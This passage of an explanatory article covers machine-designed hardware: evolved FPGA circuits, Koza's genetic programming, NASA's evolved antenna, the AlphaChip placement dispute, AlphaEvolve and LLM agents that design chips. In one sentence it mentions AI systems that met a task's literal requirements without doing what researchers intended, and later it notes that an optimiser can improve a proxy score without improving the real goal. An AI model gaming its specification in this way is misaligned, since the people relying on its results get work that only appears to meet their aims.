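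where k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. Apart from the scale, this is the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones. A circuit that averages 2.5 volts for both scores zero. One that averages 3 volts for one tone and 2 for the other scores a fifth as much as a perfect circuit, whose gap is 5 volts. The vertical bars mean that either tone can produce the higher voltage.

Thompson had to get this formula right before anything would evolve. In earlier experiments, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0. Those failed, and he concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements. Without the constants, a plain wire from input to output earned a few points because it gave slightly different readings for the two tones, and the population got stuck on this useless circuit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,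 Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from more recent AI systems, some of which met the literal requirements of a task without doing what the researchers wanted.

After scoring all 50 strings, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen according to rank, so the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as a middle-ranked one. With a probability of 0.7, it cut two parents at the same point and joined the beginning of one to the end of the other. It then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.15%, or about 2.7 changes per string.

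Testing one string took five seconds, so each generation took about four minutes and all 5,000 took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on a different project during that time.

### From a constant voltage to a working detector

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one scored slightly above zero because of measurement noise. The table shows how the output of the best circuit changed.

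| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts | constant 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady low | steady high |

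By generation 1,100, the best circuit handled the 1 kHz tone almost perfectly. By generation 1,400, that behaviour had disappeared, and the best circuit's output was partly correct for both tones. At some point before generation 2,800, the high and low outputs swapped, which did not affect the score. At generation 3,500, the output still had rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations produced no visible change.

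The final circuit also gave sensible outputs for tones that had not been used to evolve it. At its normal temperature, its output was a steady 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz. From 1.6 to 4.5 kHz, the output switched rapidly between the two voltages.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. (A few of the 32 had no wired path to the output.)

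### Why it mattered that the chip was real

A logic gate is a small group of transistors. In ordinary digital design, the transistors are nearly always fully on or fully off, so engineers can treat each voltage as a 1 or a 0 and ignore everything in between. To do this, they must follow rules, such as using a clock to give signals time to settle before the next step. The rules let them split a design into parts and understand each part separately. Thompson argues that people have little choice but to follow such rules, because without them they would have to work out how every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit affects the others.

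The genetic algorithm scored circuits using only the voltage at the output pin, so it could keep a circuit whose transistors operated between on and off as long as the score went up. As early as generation 220, the output contained a ripple too fast for the chip's gates to switch fully between 0 and 1. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

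An ordinary digital simulation treats each gate as an ideal switch with a fixed delay. If Thompson had scored the candidates in such a simulation, it would have left out the analogue effects that the final circuit used, and the search would have had to find a different circuit or fail. A much more detailed simulation could include some of these effects, but it would be slow and still wouldn't reproduce the small peculiarities of one chip.

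### Limits of temperature and place

Those peculiarities are also a weakness, because a circuit that depends on them may fail when they change. During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson later heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought that nobody could reasonably expect more, since its timing depended on electrical properties that vary with temperature. But manufacturers typically guarantee that even cheap commercial chips will work from 0 to 70 °C.

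Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations (about seven hours) the best circuit was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit did worse, but another one worked perfectly.

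The 1996 paper reports no test on a second chip. Thompson expected trouble on other chips because no two have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each candidate on its performance across all ten. He was hopeful that this would work but did not promise it.

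Nobody gave the same task to a human designer. Thompson thought it "reasonable to claim" that the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a person would need, but he added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The conditions also favoured the machine. An engineer building a tone detector would use a clock and be expected to make the detector work on every chip. The experiment doesn't compare the search with an expert, but it is good evidence that a blind search can find a circuit that knowledgeable people thought impossible.

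### Growing a circuit from a single wire

By contrast, John Koza and his colleagues evolved analogue circuits from standard components and tested them in simulation. Koza (2010) explains the method in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*.

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. Here, each program is a set of instructions for building a circuit. Construction starts from a very simple circuit, often with just one wire that the instructions can change. An instruction may replace the wire with a resistor or a capacitor, split it into two wires in series or in parallel, or connect it to a distant point. Later instructions can alter the new parts. The program also sets each component's value, so the search covers both the layout and the values.

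The finished circuit is a list of components and their connections, the same format that engineers use in circuit simulators. A simulator calculates how the circuit would behave, and the fitness function compares this with the specification. The evolutionary algorithm then makes new programs from the best ones, for example by exchanging blocks of instructions between them.

One of the team's targets was a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. A capacitor of C farads resists an alternating current of frequency f by

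1 ÷ (2πfC) ohms.

A one-microfarad capacitor has an impedance of 159 ohms at 1 kHz but only 16 ohms at 10 kHz. A capacitor between the signal path and the ground therefore diverts high frequencies more easily than low ones. The best circuit in the first, random generation contained one such capacitor and nothing else useful. It was a poor filter but better than none, and the search could build on it. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and a coil in the signal path. It would have infringed a patent that George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph received in 1917.

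An electrical engineer can recognise a ladder like that at a glance. Koza considers this an advantage of working with the components and notation engineers already use, because people are more likely to trust a design they can read.

### What "human-competitive" means

Koza calls a machine's result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

- It matches or improves on an invention that somebody patented in the past, or would qualify for a patent today.
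- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive that a recognised international panel of experts maintains.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when somebody first discovered it.
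- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

By 2010, Koza knew of 76 results that met at least one of these criteria, in fields from lens design to software repair. His own group produced 28 of them between 1987 and 2002. Some of the criteria are easier to meet than "human-competitive" suggests. One of the 76 results is a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. Another is the computer's rediscovery of Campbell's filter, 79 years after it was invented.

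By the end of 2003, Koza's team had counted 21 cases in which genetic programming reproduced what an earlier patented invention did. Fifteen of the inventions dated from the twentieth century and six from after 1 January 2000. Most were circuits. In 11 of the 21 cases, the evolved design infringed the patent, and in the other ten it did the same job in a different way. (Four of the cases refer to a whole class of inventions, such as amplifiers, for which there are hundreds of patents.)

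The recent patents are a harder test than the old ones. Their inventors had modern design software, as MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* pointed out in 2001. In *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming*, Koza, Keane and Streeter (2004) began by searching new patents from companies and universities. They gave their program only a high-level statement of what each circuit was supposed to do. For the six recent circuits in Koza's later count, the runs lasted about 80 hours on a cluster of 1,000 computers. Only one of the six evolved circuits infringed the original patent. Some of the others used the inventor's principle in a different arrangement, and some did not resemble the inventor's solution at all.

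### Why a matched patent is not a beaten engineer

A patent office checks that an invention is new and not obvious, but not that it is the best available. Koza himself writes that a patented design is one solution to a problem and not necessarily an optimal one.

Inventors also have to notice that a problem is worth solving, without knowing whether a solution exists. Koza's team got the problem from the patent, which also assured them that it was solvable. The fitness function may leave out something important, as it did for the block-stacking program that took 2,319 moves. Koza concedes that it generally omits some of what the inventor had in mind, so an evolved circuit could count as a match and still be too expensive to manufacture.

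The list of 21 includes only successes, and the team chose which patents to try. It omits the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

Koza's claim to have beaten human work is stronger in a neighbouring field, the design of controllers, which keep a machine at a set speed or temperature. After a run of almost 29 days, genetic programming produced new controllers and new rules for tuning existing ones. Koza reports that these outperformed two well-known sets of tuning rules, the older from 1942. The team received a US patent for its controllers and rules in 2005.

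A machine might also invent something valuable that nobody recognises. When MIT Technology Review asked when genetic programming would produce original inventions, Koza laughed and said, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." An expert would have had to look through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out.

### The antenna that flew on ST5

The closest thing to a contest between evolution and a professional designer was the design of antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across. As Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, NASA hired a laboratory at New Mexico State University to design the antennas by conventional methods. A group that included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on the same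 problem independently.

The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. At angles from 40° to 80° away from straight up, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to reflect very little power back towards the transmitter. The limit on reflections was a standing wave ratio of 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, which corresponds to

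((1.2 − 1) ÷ (1.2 + 1))² ≈ 0.8%

of the power.

The researchers used their experience to choose the general type of antenna, one with four identical wire arms. The genetic algorithm evolved the shape of one arm, which a short program drew in space with commands such as "move forward 1 cm" and "turn 30°". A simulator calculated each design's signal strength and reflections. Real wires are never bent exactly as planned, so the researchers scored each design several times with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This gave the designs some protection against the fragility seen in Thompson's circuit, which had evolved under one narrow set of conditions.

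The simulator sped up the calculation by treating the top of the satellite as an infinite sheet of metal, so the researchers still had to build and measure the best designs. Lohn and colleagues report that the antenna they chose met the requirements in a test chamber, although the measured reflections were slightly over the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once they had corrected the mismatch.

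NASA then moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the satellites also had to send signals upwards. The four-arm antenna could not do this because its symmetry cancelled the signal in that direction. The researchers switched to a single bent arm, changed the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the satellites launched with the new antenna on 22 March 2006, and call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

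Each satellite carried two antennas, one on the top and one on the bottom. On a full-size model of the satellite, Linden and colleagues compared evolved antennas with the contractor's design, a set of four wires wound into a helix:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two of the contractor's | 38% |
| One of each | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

They also estimate that the first evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's helix. The evolved antenna did not need an extra circuit that the helix required.

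The figures are not decisive, because the two antennas were designed for different targets. Besides the requirements, NASA had issued a "desired" pattern with a stronger signal close to the horizon. The contractor designed its helix for that pattern, with the approval of the mission's managers, even though the helix then did not strictly meet the original requirements. The researchers who evolved the other antenna aimed only for the requirements, and they made the comparison themselves. Their published measurements are also labelled as those of a different evolved antenna from the one that flew, so the percentages may not apply to the flight design.

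*An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, a chapter from before the launch, more cautiously describes the first evolved antennas as comparable in performance to the contractor's. That seems a fair summary of the evidence on quality. The speed of the redesign after the orbit changed is more impressive, because the researchers could reuse nearly everything except the fitness function and the basic shape.

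### Why engineers kept designing circuits

In 2010, Koza predicted a growing flow of such results as computers became faster. An 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later, he calculated, and less than a minute a decade after that. Two years later, the journalist Peter Clarke, who remembered being excited by Thompson's work in the 1990s, wrote an article for EETimes under the headline *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*

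Work on evolved circuits declined partly because Thompson's chip went out of production. The chip was unusually suitable for random experiments because signals could travel through its connections in only one direction and no string of bits could damage it. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the end of this family of chips as a blow to the field. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that manufacturers did not publish the data formats of later FPGAs, so changing individual bits became complicated and error-prone, and most researchers gave it up.

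Reliability was probably a bigger obstacle. *Circuit Shorts*, in the magazine Elektor, argues that a circuit nobody fully understands is hard or even impossible to verify. Engineers have good reason to expect every copy of a conventional design to work because it follows rules about clocks and voltages, but they can rely on an evolved circuit only under the conditions in which it was tested. Testing a candidate on ten chips, at ten temperatures and five supply voltages, would involve 500 combinations. At five seconds each, that would take 42 minutes per candidate, and Thompson's experiment involved about 250,000 tests. His plan to test on ten chips in parallel would have taken no extra time, but it would have covered only ten of the 500 combinations.

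Most digital circuits also don't need this kind of search. Koza's list of promising areas includes problems that people have no idea how to solve, and problems for which an approximate answer is good enough. Neither describes a circuit that adds two numbers, because engineers already know how to build one and a version that gets 99% of sums right is useless. Antennas and analogue filters suit the method much better, because a slightly better shape or component value gives a slightly better result.

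Thompson's method is also hard to scale. He needed weeks to evolve a circuit with 100 cells, and a practical FPGA design may have tens of thousands of elements. Engineers divide large designs into modules, whereas his method treated the whole circuit as one string.

### Evolved hardware since 2020

A few researchers have returned to Thompson's experiment using open-source tools that can write configuration data for newer FPGAs. Whitley and colleagues evolved two analogue circuits, one of which produced regular pulses, and tested how well they worked when the temperature or their position on the chip changed. The 2022 paper on direct bitstream manipulation reports an evolved tone discriminator on a modern FPGA, which is a harder task than those achieved in earlier work with the new tools.

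Long before that, *Evolution in Materio* (2006) reported a similar discriminator in a physical material instead of a programmable chip. It separated tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, though not every attempt succeeded. The fitness function was the percentage of readings on the right side of a threshold. Similar scoring had failed for Thompson, so his conclusion that a score must reward tiny changes in voltage may not hold for every material.

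The newest work, *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026), trains a neural network to configure and repair circuits. Once trained, the network calculates the changes directly instead of searching through a population of thousands of candidates. It corrected more than 99.99% of errors, even when the faults were up to five times as large as any in its training. It also worked on circuits with more than 450 nodes after training on circuits with 264. Unlike Thompson's circuit, the finished circuits have gates that follow ordinary digital logic, so engineers can still verify them mathematically.

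*VPR-Evolve* (2026) applies evolution to circuit-design software. A fixed algorithm normally places a circuit's elements on an FPGA and routes the connections between them. In this system, language models rewrite that algorithm, run the new version, and use the measured results to guide the next attempt. The language models did not design the test circuits, which had between 37,000 and 167,000 elements, far more than Thompson's 100 cells.

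## Machine-designed chips in industry

Engineers largely gave up evolving circuits, but chip companies now use other kinds of machine search for parts of their ordinary design work. A design usually starts as hardware code, which describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. Software translates the code into logic gates, engineers decide where the large parts go, and more software routes the wires. For chips that send or receive radio signals, engineers also design pieces of metal whose shape affects the signal. Machines now do some of the work at each of these steps, but few of the methods are evolutionary.

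| Design step | What the machine chooses | Main method | Evolutionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing hardware code | The text that describes the circuit | Agents built on language models | Usually not |
| Designing arithmetic circuits | The gates that add or multiply, and their connections | Reinforcement learning, or a search in which language models rewrite the code | Only the search with language models |
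| Placing blocks | The position of each large part | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Shaping radio components | The pattern of metal | A neural network that predicts how a pattern will behave, combined with a search | Only if the search is a genetic algorithm |

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. A single program learns from its own attempts, without the breeding population of designs used in evolutionary methods.

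### How Google's program places blocks

The best-known industrial example is a program that Google later named AlphaChip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) explains that a chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block contains large components called macros, mostly memory, and a great many small logic gates called standard cells. Their positions matter because long wires slow signals down and waste power. A human designer arranges the macros, waits up to 72 hours for software to evaluate the result, and tries again, often for months. Arranging 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares allows more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ layouts.

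AlphaChip places one macro at a time. A neural network receives the list of connections, the layout so far and the next macro, and gives each free square on the grid a probability. After the last macro, a simpler method positions groups of standard cells by treating the wires between them as springs. Only then does the program receive a score:

score = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

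All three terms are quick estimates. The usual estimate of wirelength is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect. For points at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 1), that gives 5 + 4 = 9. The score does not measure whether signals arrive on time, because nobody can calculate that accurately before the wires are in place.

AlphaChip first trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then spent up to six hours on each new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared it with manual layouts and with RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, on five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI. The table shows the number of blocks on which AlphaChip did better.

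| Measure | Better than manual layout (of 5) | Better than RePlAce (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 5 | 5 |
| Total lateness of all late signals | 2 | 4 |
| Power | 3 | 2, with one tie |
| Wirelength | 3 | 2 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 | 4, with one tie |

Mirhoseini and colleagues describe the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones on every key measure. That is fair for wirelength and power but generous for total lateness, which was 73% worse than in the manual layout on one block and 45% worse on another. The program's clearest advantage was its speed.

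Google then used the layouts in chips it manufactured. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the Trillium generation, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and reports that they needed less wire on average than those of Google's own engineers in all three TPU generations.

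### Did AlphaChip beat the alternatives?

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested Google's published code on publicly available designs. They had to rebuild some components that Google had released only in unreadable form. Human designers, a commercial program from Cadence and a method called simulated annealing all produced better layouts than Google's code.

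Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s. It starts with a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the layout. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, but less often as the run goes on.

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, criticized the original comparison. The six-hour figure left out the 48 hours of training. Mirhoseini and colleagues did not describe the skill or effort of the human designers, and they reported results for only five of the many TPU blocks. Markov argued that their version of simulated annealing was weak and lacked some useful kinds of move. He also objected that the program relied on a rough layout from commercial software, a step the original paper did not mention.

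Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped the practice stage, in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and chosen designs for older manufacturing technology. These objections were serious, especially the first, because learning from earlier chips is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage.

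Cheng, Kahng and their colleagues therefore repeated the work. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, they began with the practised version that Google had released in 2024. They used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended amount of training, and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They also improved simulated annealing. In the new version, 80 searches run side by side, and at nine points copies of the best eight replace the rest. (That makes AlphaChip's rival more like evolution than AlphaChip is, although the layouts never exchange parts.)

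The researchers tested three processor designs in three technologies. Simulated annealing got the best score in six of the nine cases and Google's method in the other three. Annealing also needed less wire than the practised AlphaChip in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in more than half of the cases, so it did not lose on everything. But on the larger designs human experts beat it almost throughout. These are the results for a four-core processor in 7-nanometre technology:

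| Method | AlphaChip's own cost measure (lower is better) | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, after practice | 0.908 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 1.145 | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 |

The expert's layout was the worst of the four on the measure that AlphaChip is designed to minimise, but the best on wirelength and timing. Cadence's program beat the expert on both in about 40 minutes. Over 30 layouts of a smaller processor, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's measure had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the final wirelength, but only 0.05 and 0.09 with the two measures of how late signals arrive, where zero means no relationship. A program can therefore get much better at minimising AlphaChip's measure without producing a faster chip.

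Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that language models also train on a rough substitute, guessing the next word. They also criticized the earlier study for looking only at layouts that scored well, which tends to weaken any correlation. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the newer study, though less strongly.

One criticism of AlphaChip, that it benefited from a rough layout made by commercial software, now has little support. In 2023, that layout seemed to improve AlphaChip's results by up to 10%. When Cheng and colleagues removed it in their updated study, the results hardly changed, as Goldie and colleagues had reported from their own test.

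The updated study is the best public evidence, and it goes against the claim that AlphaChip is superhuman. It also found that one run could learn the task while another with identical settings on the same machine failed. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's slow learning partly to the lack of any reward until the last macro is placed. The paper proposes using experts' layouts to learn what makes a layout good, so matching experts is still a goal for such programs.

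### What outsiders cannot check

Google has not released the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original comparison, judge the manual layouts, or check Markov's suspicion that the practice blocks closely resembled the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny this and say he has no evidence for it.

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from a private test at Google in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts. The test was well designed, but the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons with their software, so the engineers could not publish the details.

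Google manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, so the layouts were good enough to use. Markov suggests that Google might have used an inferior tool of its own on blocks where speed didn't matter. Goldie and colleagues answer that Google cares far more about its chips than about a research paper, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the program. Their answer is convincing, but simulated annealing might still have done just as well. A second team inside Google, whose co-authors included Markov, had access to the private blocks and concluded that annealing usually did better. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that the team's experiments did not support its claims, and that their own runs of AlphaChip beat the team's annealing.

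Both sides' results could be right, because AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks and may work better on other TPU blocks than on the processors that Cheng and colleagues tested. Each party also has a stake in the dispute. Kahng co-wrote RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues note that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

*Nature* investigated the original paper, which it had published, in 2023 and 2024 and let it stand with an addendum. *Updates Spark Uproar*, a news report in *Communications of the ACM*, says that Google and DeepMind did not provide results on public test designs when the magazine asked for them. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told the magazine that people can't say the claims are wrong, but the community has not been able to verify them.

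### Arithmetic circuits and AlphaEvolve

Arithmetic circuits are easier to judge than layouts because every input has one correct answer. The simplest adder works like addition on paper, passing a carry from each digit to the next. With 64 binary digits, a carry may pass through 64 stages. Faster adders combine the carries from groups of digits in a tree, which can have as few as six levels because 2⁶ = 64, but they need more gates and wires. Many possible trees are intermediate in size and speed between the smallest adder and the fastest. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to choose among them and put the resulting circuits in its Hopper processors, announced in 2022.

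AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an evolutionary system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model mutates some of the better programs in a population, with an automatic evaluator as the fitness function. Unlike Thompson's algorithm, which flipped bits at random, a language model can make changes that are likely to work because it has learned from a lot of existing code.

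A person first has to give AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used it to speed up TPU software, only high-ranking programs that give correct results return to the population. AlphaEvolve can also keep several populations separate so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

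In the white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues describe how it changed the hardware code of a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. The new version left out some unnecessary bits. Suppose a circuit multiplies two four-bit numbers. The largest possible product is

15 × 15 = 225,

which fits into eight bits, so a ninth bit would always be zero and the circuit could do without it. The TPU's designers confirmed that the changed circuit was correct, and Google planned to use it in a coming chip. But Novikov and colleagues add that later design software had found the same simplification independently. The example shows that such a search can safely improve a circuit that experts had already optimised, but the finished chip would probably have been the same without it.

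Engineers can't check such a change by trying every input. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take about 585 years. Engineers can instead use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. To compare an old circuit with a new one, the software connects both to the same inputs and adds a signal that is 1 whenever their outputs differ. It then searches for an input that makes this signal 1. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits agree on every input, even if nobody understands why the new one works.

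The proof covers only the logic, not whether signals arrive on time. If the old circuit had a mistake, the new one will have it too. Formal verification would not have worked for Thompson's tone detector, because the proof treats every voltage as a 0 or a 1. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly argues that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result from systems like AlphaEvolve, but that these systems can work only in fields where somebody can build such an evaluator.

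### Radio components with strange shapes

At very high radio frequencies, the metal that connects the parts of a chip can also split a signal, filter it or match one part of the circuit to the next, depending on its shape. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a loop or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions. For each adjustment they have to simulate the electric and magnetic fields around the metal, which is slow.

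In December 2024, Emir Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a different approach in *Nature Communications*, which lets the metal take almost any shape. A component made of a 20 × 20 grid of squares, each with or without metal, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. They trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a new pattern would behave, so that a search could use these predictions instead of most of the simulations.

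If a simulation takes a minute and the network takes a thousandth of a second, trying 100,000 patterns would take 69 days with the simulator and 100 seconds with the network. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing* describes the same advantage in optics, where a trained network was orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation at calculating how tiny particles scatter light. The network can be wrong about patterns unlike those it has seen, and a search for the highest predicted performance may select patterns whose performance it overestimates, so the final design still needs a full simulation or a measurement.

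Karahan and colleagues had amplifier chips manufactured and measured them, so their evidence does not depend only on the network. Many of the metal patterns look random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them but that they can work better than conventional designs. He also warned that the software still produces faulty arrangements that people have to correct, and said that the aim was to make designers more productive rather than to replace them. Ordinary field simulation can predict how a pattern will behave, but designers lack a simple account of what each part of it is for.

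### Processors designed by AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write hardware code. That year, a team at New York University developed an eight-bit processor through an engineer-guided conversation with GPT-4 and sent it to be manufactured. More recent systems are agents, which run design software themselves, read the error messages and try again. They use general-purpose models, so unlike AlphaChip, they are not narrow systems, and most do not evolve a population of designs.

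*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It reports that an agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor design in 12 hours without human help. The processor follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The agent wrote the code and tests, fixed the errors, and adjusted the design until software calculated that it could run at 1.48 GHz. It then produced a layout file ready to send to a factory. Krishna and colleagues believe that no agent had done this before.

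The processor's reported speed is comparable to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron, so the agent did not match a current professional design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes the processor as comparatively simple and reports that the agent's first version reasoned poorly about chip architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. The newer version took 80 hours to produce an accelerator for running AI models. The paper also mentions a suspicion that the language models had seen published RISC-V processors during training, which would have made the first task easier. An accelerator for a recent technique is a better test in this respect because fewer finished examples exist for the models to have seen.

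Other projects keep a person in charge. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent planned each processor before writing and testing the code, and the researchers helped with debugging. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions such as carrying out several instructions at once, and approved the work. Agents wrote the code and tested it in 115 simulations, 40 versions prepared for an FPGA, and four runs on a physical board. Running a design on an FPGA tests its logic in hardware, but not the layout or speed of a custom chip.

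The Design Conductor processor exists only as a layout, and none of these agent projects has reported measurements from a manufactured chip. Formal verification could catch many logical errors before manufacturing. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, cites several attempts to have AI do the verification too, including a system called Saarthi. But formal verification only checks a circuit against its specification, and an agent that misreads the requirements may write the same mistake into both.

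## What people found when they examined why the systems work

Formal verification lets engineers confirm that an unfamiliar circuit is correct without learning how it works. Understanding how it works requires studying the circuit itself, and researchers have studied Adrian Thompson's tone detector unusually thoroughly. The part nobody could explain was its physical mechanism.

### Which cells of the tone detector mattered

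Thompson first traced every path in the wiring that led to the output. He ignored the cells and wires that weren't on one, which left about half of the circuit.

Thompson then wrote a program to find which cells the circuit could do without. The program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, which he called clamping, and measured how well the circuit still told the two tones apart. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

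Some cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for the program to detect. Suppose the program can't detect a drop in the score of less than 0.1%, and each of ten cells contributes 0.05%. It can clamp all ten, one after another, without detecting a drop, but the circuit ends up 0.5% worse. Thompson settled these cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to see whether a clamp caused occasional spikes in the output.

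The circuit had 32 essential cells, a few of which had no wired path to the output. Thompson reported that clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused either a few unwanted pulses or a small delay before the output changed. Only the unconnected cell at the bottom right had a severe effect when clamped. Its own output went nowhere, but two connections that the circuit used ran through it. People who retell the story often say that disabling any of the unconnected cells made the circuit fail, which overstates both their effect and how isolated the bottom-right cell was. Thompson thought that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

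### How the circuit measured a pulse

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published a much fuller analysis in 1999. They reported that the circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same type, as Thompson had expected. They also learned a good deal about how it worked on the first chip.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this was not quite true. An AND gate gives 0 if either input is 0, so one input can be enough to settle the result. The circuit contained many gates that a single input could settle in this way. When the incoming voltage went high, these gates cut the main feedback loops one after another, and within 20 nanoseconds everything in those loops stopped changing. Another loop, which supplied the circuit's output, mostly held its last value.

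Thompson and Layzell then fed in single pulses instead of continuous tones. The voltage stays high for 500 microseconds at a time in a 1 kHz square wave, and for 50 microseconds in a 10 kHz wave. The circuit responded to this length, even in a single pulse. Its output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, settling within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the gap between pulses made no difference.

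During a 500-microsecond pulse, the evolved circuit's gates stopped after 20 nanoseconds and stayed inactive until the pulse ended, but the output afterwards depended on how long they had been inactive.

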